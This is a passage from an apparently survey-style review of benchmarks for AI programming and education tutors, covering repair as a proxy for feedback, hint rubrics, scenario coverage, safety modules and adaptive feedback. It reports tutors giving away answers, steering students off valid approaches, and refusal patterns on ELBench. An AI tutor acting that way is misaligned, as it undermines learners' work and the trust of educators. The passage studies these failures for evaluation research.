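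Students' programs are messier than these functions, and a program with several faults may have no single smallest repair. Even with the inserted bugs, a blind check of 100 heavily edited repairs found that roughly one in six of the classifiable ones were valid alternatives. But training a model only to pass tests is likely to make unnecessary rewriting worse. In *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), rewarding correctness alone produced more correct repairs but steadily larger rewrites.

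### Repair as a proxy for feedback

Tests can mark thousands of repairs with little effort, while explanations and hints need a human or an AI judge. *Hints-In-Browser* (2024) states that repair scores are a good proxy for the quality of feedback. This is plausible, since a model that can fix a program has probably found what is wrong with it.

In *Using Program Repair as a Proxy for Language Models' Feedback Ability in Programming Education* (2024), Koutcheme, Dainese and Hellas tested language models on students' incorrect final submissions. Models' ability to repair programs correlated strongly with their ability to give feedback. This doesn't show that repair skill produces good feedback, because stronger models tend to do better at both. A more informative experiment is to train a model on repair alone and see whether its feedback improves.

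In *Direct Repair Optimization*, Koutcheme, Dainese and Hellas (2025) trained two small models, a Llama and a Qwen with about 3 billion parameters each, to repair students' programs. They rewarded one version of each model for repairs that passed the tests and stayed close to the student's code. They trained a second version to imitate GPT-4o-mini's repairs and the reasoning behind them, and a third by imitation followed by one round of reward training. None of the versions was trained on examples of feedback. Each version then wrote explanations and hints for 711 incorrect programs, and a reply met a criterion only if two AI judges agreed that it did.

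| Model | Training | Accurate explanations (%) | Correct hints (%) | Hints that conceal the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 37.4 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Llama | Reward | 43.5 | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama | Imitation | 42.9 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Llama | Imitation, then reward | 59.4 | 53.9 | 51.9 |
| Qwen | None | 49.6 | 85.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen | Reward | 59.8 | 90.7 | 88.3 |
| Qwen | Imitation | 59.1 | 91.4 | 85.9 |
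| Qwen | Imitation, then reward | 60.3 | 91.6 | 85.0 |

Training on repair improved the explanations every time, which is better evidence for the proxy than the correlation was. But the Llama model with both kinds of training wrote worse hints than the untrained one and gave away more answers, even though it explained bugs far better. Koutcheme and colleagues divide feedback into noticing a mistake and communicating it to the learner, and argue that repairing code draws only on the first. The Llama results fit that account well, but they come from one small model, and no human marked the feedback.

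A bad repair score is thus a good reason to distrust a model's explanations. For hints, there is no substitute for reading the hints.

### Marking the hint itself

*CSTutorBench*, the test of tutors for visual block programming, has a rubric that suits the loop example. It gives each reply up to two points on each of eight criteria. Consider three replies to the student who wrote `total`:

- Full repair: "Change `range(1, n)` to `range(1, n + 1)`."
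- Vague hint: "Not quite right yet. Check your code again."
- Good hint: "Try n = 4 and write down each value that i takes. Which numbers did you want to add?"

All three are short, accurate, polite, easy to read and free of jargon, so they get the same ten points on five of the criteria. The table shows plausible marks for the other criteria.

| Reply | Unit tests | Tells the student what to try next | Fits this student's program | Guides without giving the answer | Total (of 16) |
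|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full repair | Pass | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Vague hint | Nothing to run | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Good hint | Nothing to run | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

The tests can score only the full repair, which leaves the student nothing to work out. The rubric ranks the good hint first, but the full repair loses just two points out of 16, and the useless hint still gets 69%. Real results show the same weakness. In *CSTutorBench*, GPT-OSS 20B scored 64% overall but 6% for guiding without giving the answer. Anyone choosing a tutor should check that criterion separately, since high marks for politeness and simple language can hide a failure on it.

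Scores also depend on the choice of judge. Phi-4, one of the small models first tried as a judge, gave 91–96% to a set of replies that a human rater scored at 61%.

Some of this marking needs no judgement. *EduGuard* (2026) measures how often a tutor gives away answers when the course rules allow only hints, and one of its checks flags complete, runnable code. This check is easy to run and repeat, but on its own it would miss the one-line repair above, which gives away the answer without being a complete program. Training can also make tutors give away answers less often. In *SocraticRepair*, Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on synthetic tutoring conversations, and it revealed solutions too early much less often than a general-purpose model.

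### Debugging by questions

A good hint, such as asking a student to list the values in `range(1, 4)`, can still fail. A student who believes that the range includes 4 will write down 1, 2, 3 and 4 and see nothing wrong, so this student needs evidence that 4 is excluded.

*Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code* (Al-Hossami and Bunescu, 2025) tests whether models can help students debug their code through Socratic questioning. An earlier benchmark, *Can Language Models Employ the Socratic Method?* (2023), had 57 bugs with conversations written by people. The newer one has 227 buggy programs, each based on one of 40 misconceptions. The model first writes a chain of reasoning that starts from a failed test and ends by contradicting the student's belief. It then turns that reasoning into a conversation in which the tutor only asks questions.

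For `total`, the chain could start from `total(1)`, which should return 1 but returns 0. If `range(1, 1)` included 1, as the student believes, the loop would add 1 to `s` and the function would return 1. It returns 0, so the loop adds nothing, and the range can't include 1. The student can check every step. A chain that used the rule "`range` leaves out its end value" would fail the benchmark's criteria, because it would assume what the student has yet to discover.

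GPT-5 wrote valid chains for up to 91.1% of the programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 87.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 85.3%. Up to 98.7% of the conversations were valid, but a conversation counts as valid if each question leads to its step in the chain without stating it, even if the chain itself is wrong. In one configuration, GPT-5-mini wrote valid chains for 59.5% of the programs and valid conversations for 92.1%, so at least about a third of its conversations led the student through an invalid chain.

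The task is also easier than tutoring. The prompt includes the misconception, so the model doesn't have to diagnose it. The model also writes both the tutor's and the student's lines, so the student always draws the right conclusion. The judge, itself a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave verdicts that matched a human expert's on only 23 of 30 chains, though the expert was strict about terminology.

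Van Mullem and colleagues instead used 170 questions that real students had asked in a Python course. An expert wrote a model answer to each, and an AI judge scored other answers from 0 to 5 by how well they covered the expert's teaching points. The course staff's original replies averaged 2.93, and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.34. Van Mullem and colleagues conclude that models can outperform typical educator replies, but the staff had written theirs under time pressure, and the score rewards completeness, which isn't always what helps a student most. One of the expert's answers contains the corrected line of code, so a reply that only supplied that line could score well here but lose marks under a rubric that rewards restraint.

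Another difficulty is that many problems have several correct solutions. *MUSE* (Cen and Sonkar, 2026) used 150 problems with three valid approaches each, and had a simulated student propose an approach that differed from the tutor's first suggestion. When the student's reasoning was sound, the four open models supported the student's approach in only 34–47% of conversations, even though general advice counted as support. The range was 46–59% when the tutor began by asking something like "What have you tried so far?" The models often steered students away from work that would have succeeded. A repair benchmark can penalise this by counting changed code, but if the tutor objects early enough, the student may never write their own solution.

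### What running the code cannot show

Programming benchmarks can run code to check more than finished programs, and few other subjects have checks this easy and exact. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), one group of students received a test case that their program was supposed to fail. A computer can check this feedback by running the program on the test case. Benchmarks can also test students after they receive help. *Training Turn-by-Turn Verifiers for Dialogue Tutoring Agents* (2025) scores coding tutors partly by how well simulated students do on coding tests, though real students may behave differently.

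But whether a student's next program passes is a crude measure of how much the feedback helped. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) compared three formats of AI feedback with compiler errors alone and found that students solved very similar shares of assignments, though those who got feedback on a single issue made the smallest changes between submissions. *It's Complicated* (2026) cites a comparison of the same three formats in which each was associated with faster solving than no AI feedback.

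Readers' opinions of an explanation are also an unreliable measure of how much it helps them. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) found that programmers of different levels rated AI-rewritten error messages as more readable and less demanding than Python's own. However, the rewritten messages did not reliably help them fix more bugs, fix them faster or use fewer attempts. A rubric that rewards clear wording could therefore give a higher score to an explanation that is no more useful.

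The deeper problem is that students who submit identical programs may have learned different amounts. One student pastes in `range(1, n + 1)`, another works out why the loop stopped early, and both submit the same correct function. Even in logs of students using a chatbot for coursework, such as StudyChat, the final code alone doesn't show which student understood the loop. As with fractions, testing that requires a new exercise done without help, which a computer can mark as easily as the first. For example, students could write a countdown from n to 1, where `range` again stops before its end value.

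## How many educational scenarios a benchmark covers

Programming benchmarks mostly test one kind of situation, in which a student needs help with a faulty program. Teachers and students also use language models to plan lessons, mark work and cope with exam nerves. Several research teams have tried to cover more of these uses, and they report between four and 330 scenarios per benchmark. These numbers are hard to compare because the teams count different things.

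### What counts as a scenario

Suppose a benchmark contains an item in which a pupil asks for help with 1/2 + 1/3. An item in which a teacher asks for a lesson plan on adding fractions would add a new scenario. A Chinese translation of the pupil's item, a harder sum or a question about photosynthesis would extend the benchmark's coverage of languages, difficulty levels or subjects, but the scenario would still be a pupil asking for help.

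A practical way to count scenarios is to treat two tasks as separate scenarios when they need different rubrics. A hint about fractions and a hint about photosynthesis can both be marked down for giving the answer away, but a lesson plan should contain the answers.

The largest counts are smaller when scenarios are counted this way. The 2026 version of *Elmes* includes Edu-330, a benchmark whose 330 scenarios are all the combinations of 11 subjects, three age bands and ten types of task, so it has ten scenarios in the sense used here. The distinction between a new scenario and a new combination isn't perfectly sharp, because the software writes a separate rubric for each combination. Its rubric for teaching ancient poetry to young children includes stimulating their imagination, which would matter less in teaching fractions.

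*OmniEduBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "subjects" and "scenarios" for the same 61 categories. The benchmark has 24,602 Chinese questions, of which 18,121 test knowledge in 41 subjects. The other 6,481 concern "cultivation", which includes moral education, emotional support and guiding students' thinking. Most of the cultivation questions are multiple-choice, so they are still exam questions, but about how to treat students. Teaching feedback and support, the category closest to tutoring, has only 193 questions, less than 1% of the total.

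OmniEduBench's scores are also hard to interpret. To make the benchmark difficult, Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that both QwQ-32B and Qwen3-235B had answered wrongly. QwQ-32B should therefore do badly, but it scored 70.27% on the cultivation questions, the highest of the 11 models tested. Faulty answer keys, different settings or unstable answers could explain this, and each would be a reason to distrust the ranking.

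### EduBench's nine scenarios

EduBench, which Xu and colleagues built in response to their own complaint, has a more defensible count of nine scenarios, which differ in who is asking, what the model receives and what it must produce. Five are for students and four for teachers. Within each scenario, the researchers varied the subject, level, language (Chinese or English) and question type, which gave over 4,000 contexts. They then used GPT-4o to write 18,821 queries to fit these contexts.

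The table lists the scenarios with the average scores of five models on a ten-point scale, first from the AI judge, DeepSeek V3, and then from a human annotator.

| Scenario | The model receives | It must produce | Queries | AI judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | A question | An answer | 2,634 | 9.31 | 7.36 |
| Error correction | A question and a wrong answer | The right answer and an explanation | 1,970 | 9.09 | 8.19 |
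| Idea provision | A question | An approach to solving it | 2,692 | 8.51 | 8.08 |
| Personalised learning support | A student profile | A study plan and recommendations | 909 | 9.07 | 8.04 |
| Emotional support | A conversation with a student | An analysis of the student's feelings, with comfort and advice | 2,418 | 9.00 | 8.04 |
| Question generation | A topic, level and question type | A question | 2,696 | 9.03 | 8.13 |
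| Automatic grading | A question and a student's answer | A score, its reasons and feedback | 2,004 | 6.95 | 7.70 |
| Teaching material generation | A topic | Lesson material | 2,671 | 9.29 | 8.02 |
| Personalised content creation | A student profile | Tailored content or tasks | 827 | 9.14 | 7.92 |

The scores come from twelve metrics in three groups: fit to the scenario, accuracy of facts and reasoning, and teaching quality. Each scenario uses only the metrics the researchers considered relevant. Instruction following applies to every scenario, while precision in finding errors applies only to error correction and grading. Role and tone apply to emotional support and teaching material.

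Using different metrics for different scenarios is sensible, since one rubric can't suit both a lesson plan and a reply to an anxious student. However, some of the metric choices work against the scenario's purpose. Idea provision is meant to test guidance, and the template for its queries includes a request to GPT-4o for help that doesn't give the answer. But the tested model is told only to provide an approach, and the metric that penalises giving away answers isn't applied, so a complete solution could score well.

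The metric for guiding pupils does apply to error correction, but the instructions for that task require a corrected answer. If a pupil writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, the model has to state 5/6. A tutor who instead asked whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2 would guide the pupil well but fail to follow the instructions.

The test is also much smaller than the full dataset. Xu and colleagues set aside 17,983 of the 18,821 queries for training models. They compared the five models on 198 queries, 11 in Chinese and 11 in English for each scenario, so most of the 4,000 contexts cannot appear in the comparison.

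Training on the larger set raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 8.44 to 8.75, slightly above DeepSeek V3's 8.66. But only DeepSeek V3 judged the trained model, and its judgements often differed from the human annotator's.

### When the judge and the human disagree

Xu and colleagues report that AI judges score about one point higher than the human. That is roughly right on average, but DeepSeek V3 scored the models highest on problem solving, where the human scored them lowest. DeepSeek V3's lowest scores, by a wide margin, were for grading. The choice of judge therefore affects whether a developer would first try to improve grading or the answers to ordinary questions.

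The researchers also tried three other AI judges. All three gave problem solving an average above 9, so all the AI judges, including DeepSeek V3, were generous on that task. Only DeepSeek V3 was harsh on grading. DeepSeek R1 gave grading an average of 7.70, the same as the human, and the other two judges gave it higher averages.

The agreement statistics look better than they are. Xu and colleagues used Kendall's W, which measures how similarly a group of raters rank the same things, and interpreted values around 0.6 as strong consistency. They report W separately for each pair of raters. For $m$ raters, W corresponds to an average rank correlation of

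$$\bar{r} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

With two raters, the rank correlation equals $2W - 1$, so two unrelated rankings give a W of about 0.5, not 0. DeepSeek V3's W of 0.63 with the human rater corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.26, and GPT-4o's 0.56 corresponds to 0.12. Tied scores are common on a ten-point scale and can lower W if the calculation ignores them, so the real agreement may be somewhat higher. Even so, 0.63 is weak evidence for choosing DeepSeek V3, because DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-Plus had the same value.

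A two-point disagreement between the AI judge and the human annotator on problem solving could come from a lenient judge, a severe annotator or both. EduBench had only one human annotator, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, so there is no way to tell whether a second person would have agreed with the first.

### EduBench against its own complaint

EduBench covers a wider range of scenarios than earlier benchmarks, and most of them require more than factual recall. It does much less to measure the interaction that Xu and colleagues said earlier benchmarks had overlooked.

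None of the nine scenarios involves students working together. Study groups appear only in the template for personalised content creation, as one of several audiences GPT-4o might design differentiated material for. The tested model never has to manage a discussion or decide which student to answer.

Every item also ends after one reply. The emotional support items contain a conversation of several turns, but GPT-4o wrote both sides in advance. The model being tested comments on the finished conversation and gets no feedback on whether its advice helped. Its prompt also includes the student's anxiety level, which reveals part of the emotional state it is supposed to infer.

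The benchmark only partly covers adaptive feedback. Two scenarios include a student profile, so they can test whether a model adapts its help to a description of a learner. Error correction and grading, where feedback matters most, include only the question and the student's answer, so two pupils who answered 2/5 for different reasons would produce the same test item.

### Safety as part of coverage

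EduBench also leaves out situations where a tutor could do harm. *EduGuardBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses EduBench's five student scenarios in 2,636 questions about harmful teaching. Each question offers several replies to a student, and the model must select all the good ones. It gets full marks if it selects exactly those, half marks if it misses some, and none if it includes a bad one.

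The bad replies are incompetent, offensive or indolent. In one example, a child is asked whether five pigeons can be split equally between two coops, and suggests putting two in each and letting the last one fly outside. An incompetent teacher agrees, an indolent one says the problem is too hard and will make sense later, and an offensive one makes fun of the idea. Incompetence was the main failure for most of the 14 models tested.

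A second part of EduGuardBench has 801 requests for help with cheating or something harmful, framed to make compliance seem justified. Human-guided marking sorts refusals into weak ones, standard ones and "educational" ones that explain the risk or the principle involved. Models that gave more educational refusals were also harder to manipulate. A chatbot can thus refuse to write a student's essay and still teach the student something.

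ELBench, published in August 2026, tests the same models on safety and teaching. It has 894 questions on general capability, 1,000 items on safety, 45 on basic education and 1,000 on "high-level cultivation", meaning judgement about what would best support a student's development. The basic-education items come from the 2025 version of *Elmes* and cover explaining a topic, writing questions with realistic settings, planning lessons across subjects and guiding a student through a problem. Only the last involves a conversation of several turns.

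### Why one average is not enough

The overall ELBench score is the plain average of the four module scores. The six leading models are tied, with scores from 83.1 to 83.7 and overlapping uncertainty intervals. The table, sorted by safety score, shows how the models differ despite their similar overall scores. The refusal column covers the 250 safety items that a model should decline.

| Model | Safety | Refusal items only | Basic education | General | Cultivation | Overall |
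|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.7 | 97.0 | 84.9 | 88.5 | 71.5 | 83.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 89.5 | 99.0 | 79.2 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| Safe-InnoSpark | 87.6 | 99.7 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86.1 | 94.7 | 88.5 | 88.2 | 69.5 | 83.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 83.0 | 61.1 | 89.7 | 86.6 | 73.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5 | 50.4 | 92.7 | 91.9 | 69.5 | 83.1 |
| InnoSpark-235B | 78.0 | 75.4 | 87.5 | 74.2 | 65.9 | 76.4 |
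| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 39.5 | 94.4 | 86.4 | 75.1 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.2 | 42.0 | 94.6 | 93.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 |

Which model ranks first overall depends on how the modules are weighted. Doubling the weight of basic education would put Gemini 3.5 Flash 1.7 points ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while doubling the weight of safety would put DeepSeek ahead by 4.1 points. Because the modules are weighted equally and basic education has so few items, each of its items affects the overall score about 22 times as much as a safety item. Jiang and colleagues sensibly treat the module scores as the main result.

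In the 2026 version of *Elmes*, the ranking of two models depends on how their scores are averaged. Eleven experts scored four models on expert-written tasks without knowing which model wrote each reply. InnoSpark, a model specialised for education, had the highest published average, at 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.92 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a plain average of the four published scenario scores puts Gemini ahead, at 4.11 to 3.99.

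Those scenario scores may contain an error too. For three of the four models, the human means and variances for guided tutoring and lesson planning are identical to three decimal places. A copying mistake seems likely, because such a match would rarely occur by chance.

ELBench provides weaker evidence that specialised models teach better. Neither InnoSpark-235B nor its safety-trained version ranks first in either education module. Several of InnoSpark's developers worked on both projects, so ELBench's unflattering result is the more credible of the two. Both results may still be right, because ELBench compared InnoSpark with newer general-purpose models.

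The low cultivation scores also need careful interpretation. In half of this module, the model chooses the best of four options, and only one expert answer counts as correct. On 105 of the 500 questions, at least eight of ten models chose the same option and were marked wrong. In one of these questions, the expert answer tells a student that standing by while a classmate is bullied is itself wrong, but every model chose a gentler option that asks about the classmate's perspective.

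Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a shared blind spot, in which models choose replies with a gentle teaching style over the reply that best serves the stated goal. That fits the bullying question, whose stated goal was responsibility. However, a similar cluster in the draft of the Pedagogy Benchmark turned out to consist of flawed questions. Asking a panel of teachers to answer the 105 questions would help show whether the models or the answer key is wrong.

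### Does safety make models worse teachers?

On ELBench, models with higher safety scores tended to score lower on basic education (a correlation of −0.83). Jiang and colleagues suggest that training models to refuse requests makes them less open, which hurts their teaching.

Nine models are too few to estimate such a correlation precisely, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.96 to −0.36. Leaving out any single model barely changes the result. But the nine include two DeepSeek models and two versions of InnoSpark, so they are not fully independent. The teaching scores are also based on just 45 items.

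The bigger problem is that the safety score combines refusals with other behaviour. The module also tests whether models redirect harmful requests constructively, answer harmless questions that sound sensitive, recognise harmful teaching and resist manipulation. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlation between safety and teaching is about −0.03 without the refusal items and about −0.86 with those items alone. The apparent conflict between safety and teaching therefore comes from how often models decline the requests in one part of the module.

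Some of those requests concern content that is sensitive in China, including state governance, "core values", ethnicity and religion. Others concern harms that matter everywhere, such as dangerous instructions and privacy violations. Most of the Chinese models refused far more of the requests than the three American ones, and the gap was 28.9 percentage points larger on the content sensitive in China. They also refused more of the requests that are harmful everywhere, so regional rules don't explain the whole difference. But for a school outside China, a low safety score may partly mean that a model will discuss politics.

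Every model scored at least 98.4% on harmless questions that sound sensitive, including the models that refused nearly everything they were supposed to refuse. This also fits poorly with the proposed explanation, because if refusal training made models generally less open, they should refuse harmless questions too. The American models have both low refusal rates and high teaching scores, but many other differences between developers could produce that pattern. A fairer test would give the same model different amounts of refusal training and then measure how well each version teaches.

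### What more scenarios can fix

Broader benchmarks are useful mainly because they show where a model is weak. A school that wants help with lesson planning can look at just the results for that task, which no exam score allows. But each new scenario needs its own items, criteria and human checks, so adding scenarios on a fixed budget leaves less evidence about each one.

*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) instead covers one subject, English as a second language, in depth. The researchers used five established frameworks for language teaching to define 12 competencies, which they divided into 31 narrower ones. The 1,000 tasks vary in 33 features of the setting, such as the learner's age, the teacher's experience and whether the class has internet access. After excluding unreliable raters, the researchers had 221 practitioners from 45 countries, whereas EduBench had one annotator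 for nine scenarios. The practitioners rated a sample of the L2-Bench tasks 4.42 out of 5 for authenticity and the scoring criteria 4.18 for adequacy.

Each L2-Bench task has its own list of pass-or-fail criteria, with points for good features and penalties for faults such as cultural insensitivity or careless use of personal data. A reply that earns 15 of 20 available points but incurs a 5-point penalty scores 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 85.5%, and did best on most tasks for teachers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on tasks for learners.

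Even with in-depth coverage, answers were still hard to judge. When practitioners graded the experts' own reference answers, they passed them on only 80.9% of the criteria, so a score in the mid-80s may be close to the practical maximum. Edgell and colleagues also point out that penalties are too rare to have much effect on the total score. A model can therefore rank highly and still occasionally make a serious mistake with a child's personal data.

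No list of scenarios is likely to be complete. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) covers students who refuse to work, withdraw, become distressed or come into conflict with others. Its 923 dialogues draw on published case studies from education and psychology, which are a better guide to what happens in classrooms than situations invented by a language model. In EduBench, these students would fall somewhere between emotional support and personalised learning support, but neither scenario tests whether a tutor can get an unwilling student to start.

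Adding scenarios also doesn't fix tests that end too early. One of L2-Bench's 12 competencies is acting as a conversation partner for someone learning English. GPT-5.4 ranks second overall but did worse on this competency than Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which all rank below it. This might be a real weakness, but every task in L2-Bench ends after a single reply, so none of the models had to keep a conversation going.

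## Testing whether feedback adapts to the learner

A benchmark can include a student profile in every item without testing whether a model uses it well. If the profile describes an anxious pupil who likes football, a model can open with reassurance, mention a penalty shoot-out, and then explain common denominators exactly as it would to anyone else. A test of adaptive feedback has to distinguish these personal touches from help that depends on what the pupil understands.

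### What counts as adapting

Feedback is adaptive only if it changes with the learner's state in a way that suits the learner. Suppose a pupil named Maya writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. A tutor could reply "The answer is 5/6", which is correct, "Good try, fractions are hard", which is kind, or "Maya, remember to find a common denominator", which uses her name. None of these replies is adaptive, because the tutor could send the same one to every pupil who makes this mistake, changing only the name.

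The right reply depends on why the pupil wrote 2/5. Asking whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2 should help a pupil who has misapplied the rule for multiplying fractions. A pupil who added the fractions as if they were quiz marks needs to see that the fractions in the sum are parts of the same whole, while the marks come from separate quizzes.

One way to test whether feedback adapts is to keep the question the same, change the learner and see whether the reply changes. In their survey of AI tutors, Adak and colleagues similarly say that a study claiming adaptation should show that changing the learner state changes what the tutor does. A model that picked its replies at random would also pass this test, so the test needs evidence about which reply suits which learner.

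Suppose half the pupils in a test are stuck and half are ready for more. The tutor can give a hint or push for harder thinking, for example by asking the pupil to explain why a method works. These invented scores show how well each action suits each pupil:

| Tutor's action | Pupil is stuck | Pupil is ready for more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hint | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Always push | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
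| Choose the better action for each pupil | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The value of adapting is the gain over the best fixed action, which here is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. In general, if $p(s)$ is the share of learners in state $s$, and $v(a,s)$ is the score for action $a$ with those learners, the largest possible gain is

$$G = \sum_s p(s)\,\max_a v(a,s) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s p(s)\,v(a,s)$$

An average score can't show whether a tutor has achieved any of this gain. Suppose another tutor tries to adapt but judges the pupil's state correctly only 60% of the time. It scores 0.9 when it is right and 0.4 on average when it is wrong, so its overall average is also 0.7. Separate scores for each learner state would show the difference between the two tutors. The tutor that always hints scores 0.9 with stuck pupils and 0.5 with the others, while the one that tries to adapt scores 0.66 and 0.74.

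The mix of pupils also matters, because if nearly all of them are stuck, a system that always gives hints would score almost as well as one that diagnoses every pupil perfectly and adapts its feedback.

### Scoring the next reply

Most tests of feedback score a single reply to a pupil's question or mistake. MRBench, for example, applies the same criteria to all 192 of its maths conversations. Zhang, Ross and colleagues point out in *When Help is Unhelpful* that MRBench penalises replies that reveal the answer, and that the reward model in MathTutorBench scores scaffolding higher than giving the answer. Neither score depends on whether the pupil needs that kind of help, so a tutor can do well by always hinting.

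In the BEA 2025 Shared Task, automatic systems competed to mark such replies. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (2025) reports that the best system for judging whether a reply identified the mistake reached a macro F1 of 71.81 out of 100, and the best for judging guidance reached 58.34. (Macro F1 gives rare marks as much weight as common ones.) The best system in another track scored much higher, 96.98, at identifying which of nine tutors had written each reply.

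*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) has a separate rubric for each of its 1,490 conversations. The conversations cover six science, maths and computing subjects at high-school level, and 828 include images, such as photos of handwritten work. The model has to clear up a student's confusion about an explanation, assess a student's solution, or give a hint to a student who is partway through a problem. Subject experts wrote 3 to 39 criteria for each conversation, and an AI judge marks each criterion as pass or fail. As in L2-Bench, the score is the points earned, minus any penalties, as a share of the points available. An essential feature earns 5 points, a less important one earns 1, and a serious fault, such as giving away the answer when the student needs a hint, loses 5.

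A rubric for the pupil who wrote 2/5 might give 5 points for pointing out that the pupil added the denominators, 5 for getting the pupil to compare 2/5 with 1/2, and 1 for an encouraging tone, with a 5-point penalty for stating the answer, 5/6. A reply that does all four things scores 6/11, or 55%. A tutor who isn't sure where the 2/5 came from might ask, in a friendly way, "How did you get the 5?" That reply would score 1/11, or 9%, even though only it would reveal which misunderstanding the pupil has.

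ChatGPT's study mode, a version of the chatbot for learners, had a similar problem. It scored 46.94%, compared with 55.33% for the underlying GPT-5 model, partly because it often gave only part of an explanation and ended with a question that went unanswered. Its complete replies also covered fewer criteria, and in one example it told a student that a flawed solution was sound.

No model scored above 56% in the 2025 *TutorBench* paper, and most models have improved little since. In December 2026, Muse Spark led Scale Labs' TutorBench leaderboard with 68.55%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.62%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 52.99%, below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.65%. The leaderboard didn't include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

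The scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose the items. They tried each conversation on five models and kept it only if at least three scored below 50%. A score of 56% on these items therefore doesn't mean that a model would miss nearly half the criteria with ordinary students.

KMP-Bench, the benchmark in *From Solver to Tutor*, also has models write the next reply, this time in a dialogue generated by another model. The prompt names the teaching principle to follow, such as Challenge, Explanation or Modelling (demonstrating a method), so the tested model doesn't have to decide what kind of help the student needs. That decision would matter a great deal for LearnLM-2.0-Flash, whose replies beat the reference reply on 77.3% of the criteria for Challenge but only 24.9% of those for Modelling. Models also made many mistakes in applying the principle they were given, and flawed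 scaffolding accounted for 32.5% of the errors the researchers analysed.

None of these benchmarks gives a model the same question from learners who understand it differently. TutorBench comes closest to measuring adaptation, because each rubric describes what a particular student needs. But a model could earn many of the points with a long reply that covers every likely misunderstanding.

### Changing what the tutor knows about the learner

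*CogBench* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can explain the same question at different levels. It contains about 2,100 maths questions, each with several valid solutions that require different levels of knowledge and reasoning. For example, a pupil can find two numbers that add up to 10 and differ by 2 (6 and 4) by trying pairs or by solving simultaneous equations, but only trying pairs suits a pupil who hasn't learned algebra. The 11 models in the study often answered correctly but struggled to pitch their explanations consistently at the intended level. This is good evidence that getting an answer right is different from fitting an explanation to a learner. However, the benchmark leaves out much about the learner, since two pupils at the same level can have different misconceptions.

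In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) varied only the information that models received about the pupil. They took 75 moments from sessions in which children solved equations with their parents' help in Lynnette, an older type of tutoring program that tracks each step. The full prompt gave the pupil's correct steps, wrong steps, hints already seen, the skills involved and the program's suggested next step. They removed each of these five in turn and had three models suggest what the parent should say, which produced 1,350 responses.

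Borchers and Shou measured how much the advice changed by converting each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then comparing the responses written with and without each piece of information. Only one of the 15 comparisons showed a significant change, which was in Llama3-70B's advice when the prompt left out the pupil's wrong steps (p = 0.035). They conclude that even the best model only marginally matched the adaptivity of older tutoring systems.

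The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. For a change to count, two responses about the same moment had to differ more than randomly paired responses, most of which concerned different moments and often different equations. A model could react sensibly to a pupil's mistake and still fall short of that threshold. The five kinds of information also overlap, so removing a hint about the suggested next step, for example, may make little difference if the prompt still includes that step. The one positive result is not very secure either, because 15 independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 41% of the time. It would be better to compare against pairs of responses to the same prompt, which would show how much the model's wording varies when nothing has changed.

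The study gives a clearer example of why quality scores don't measure adaptation. When a child was stuck on 4x − 2 = 6, Llama3-8B suggested the line "Tell me what you think you should do next to solve for x," which would suit almost any equation. Yet a classifier trained to recognise good tutoring classed 68% of Llama3-8B's responses to errors as good, compared with 55% for GPT-4o and 47% for Llama3-70B. The margins of error are wide, but there was no sign that the most generic model scored lower. All three models date from 2024, so the ranking is out of date.

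A tutor can also adapt to the stage a student's work has reached. In *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*, Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026) built FEEDTYPE, a collection of teachers' and models' comments on university essays. They sorted each comment into one of seven types, such as praise, pointing out a mistake or asking for more detail. They then tested whether the mix of types changed between drafts in a composition course taught by one instructor.

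The instructor's use of five types of comment changed significantly both from the initial draft to the revision and from the revision to the final draft. Mistral-24B, the best of the six models on this measure, showed significant changes at both stages for three types. Almousa and colleagues describe this as the closest pattern to the instructor's, but the direction of the changes gives a different impression. The table shows the percentage of comments of each type on the initial, revised and final drafts.

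| Type of comment | Teacher | Mistral-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Points out a mistake | 10.7 → 23.8 → 3.2 | 39.8 → 25.4 → 38.4 |
| Asks for clarification | 8.3 → 13.4 → 3.2 | 46.9 → 30.3 → 42.4 |
| Asks for more detail | 23.8 → 7.5 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 33.6 → 14.1 |
| Explains the assignment's requirements | 29.3 → 17.2 → 6.5 | 2.2 → 10.2 → 5.1 |
| Praises | 26.9 → 38.1 → 84.9 | 0 → 0 → 0 |

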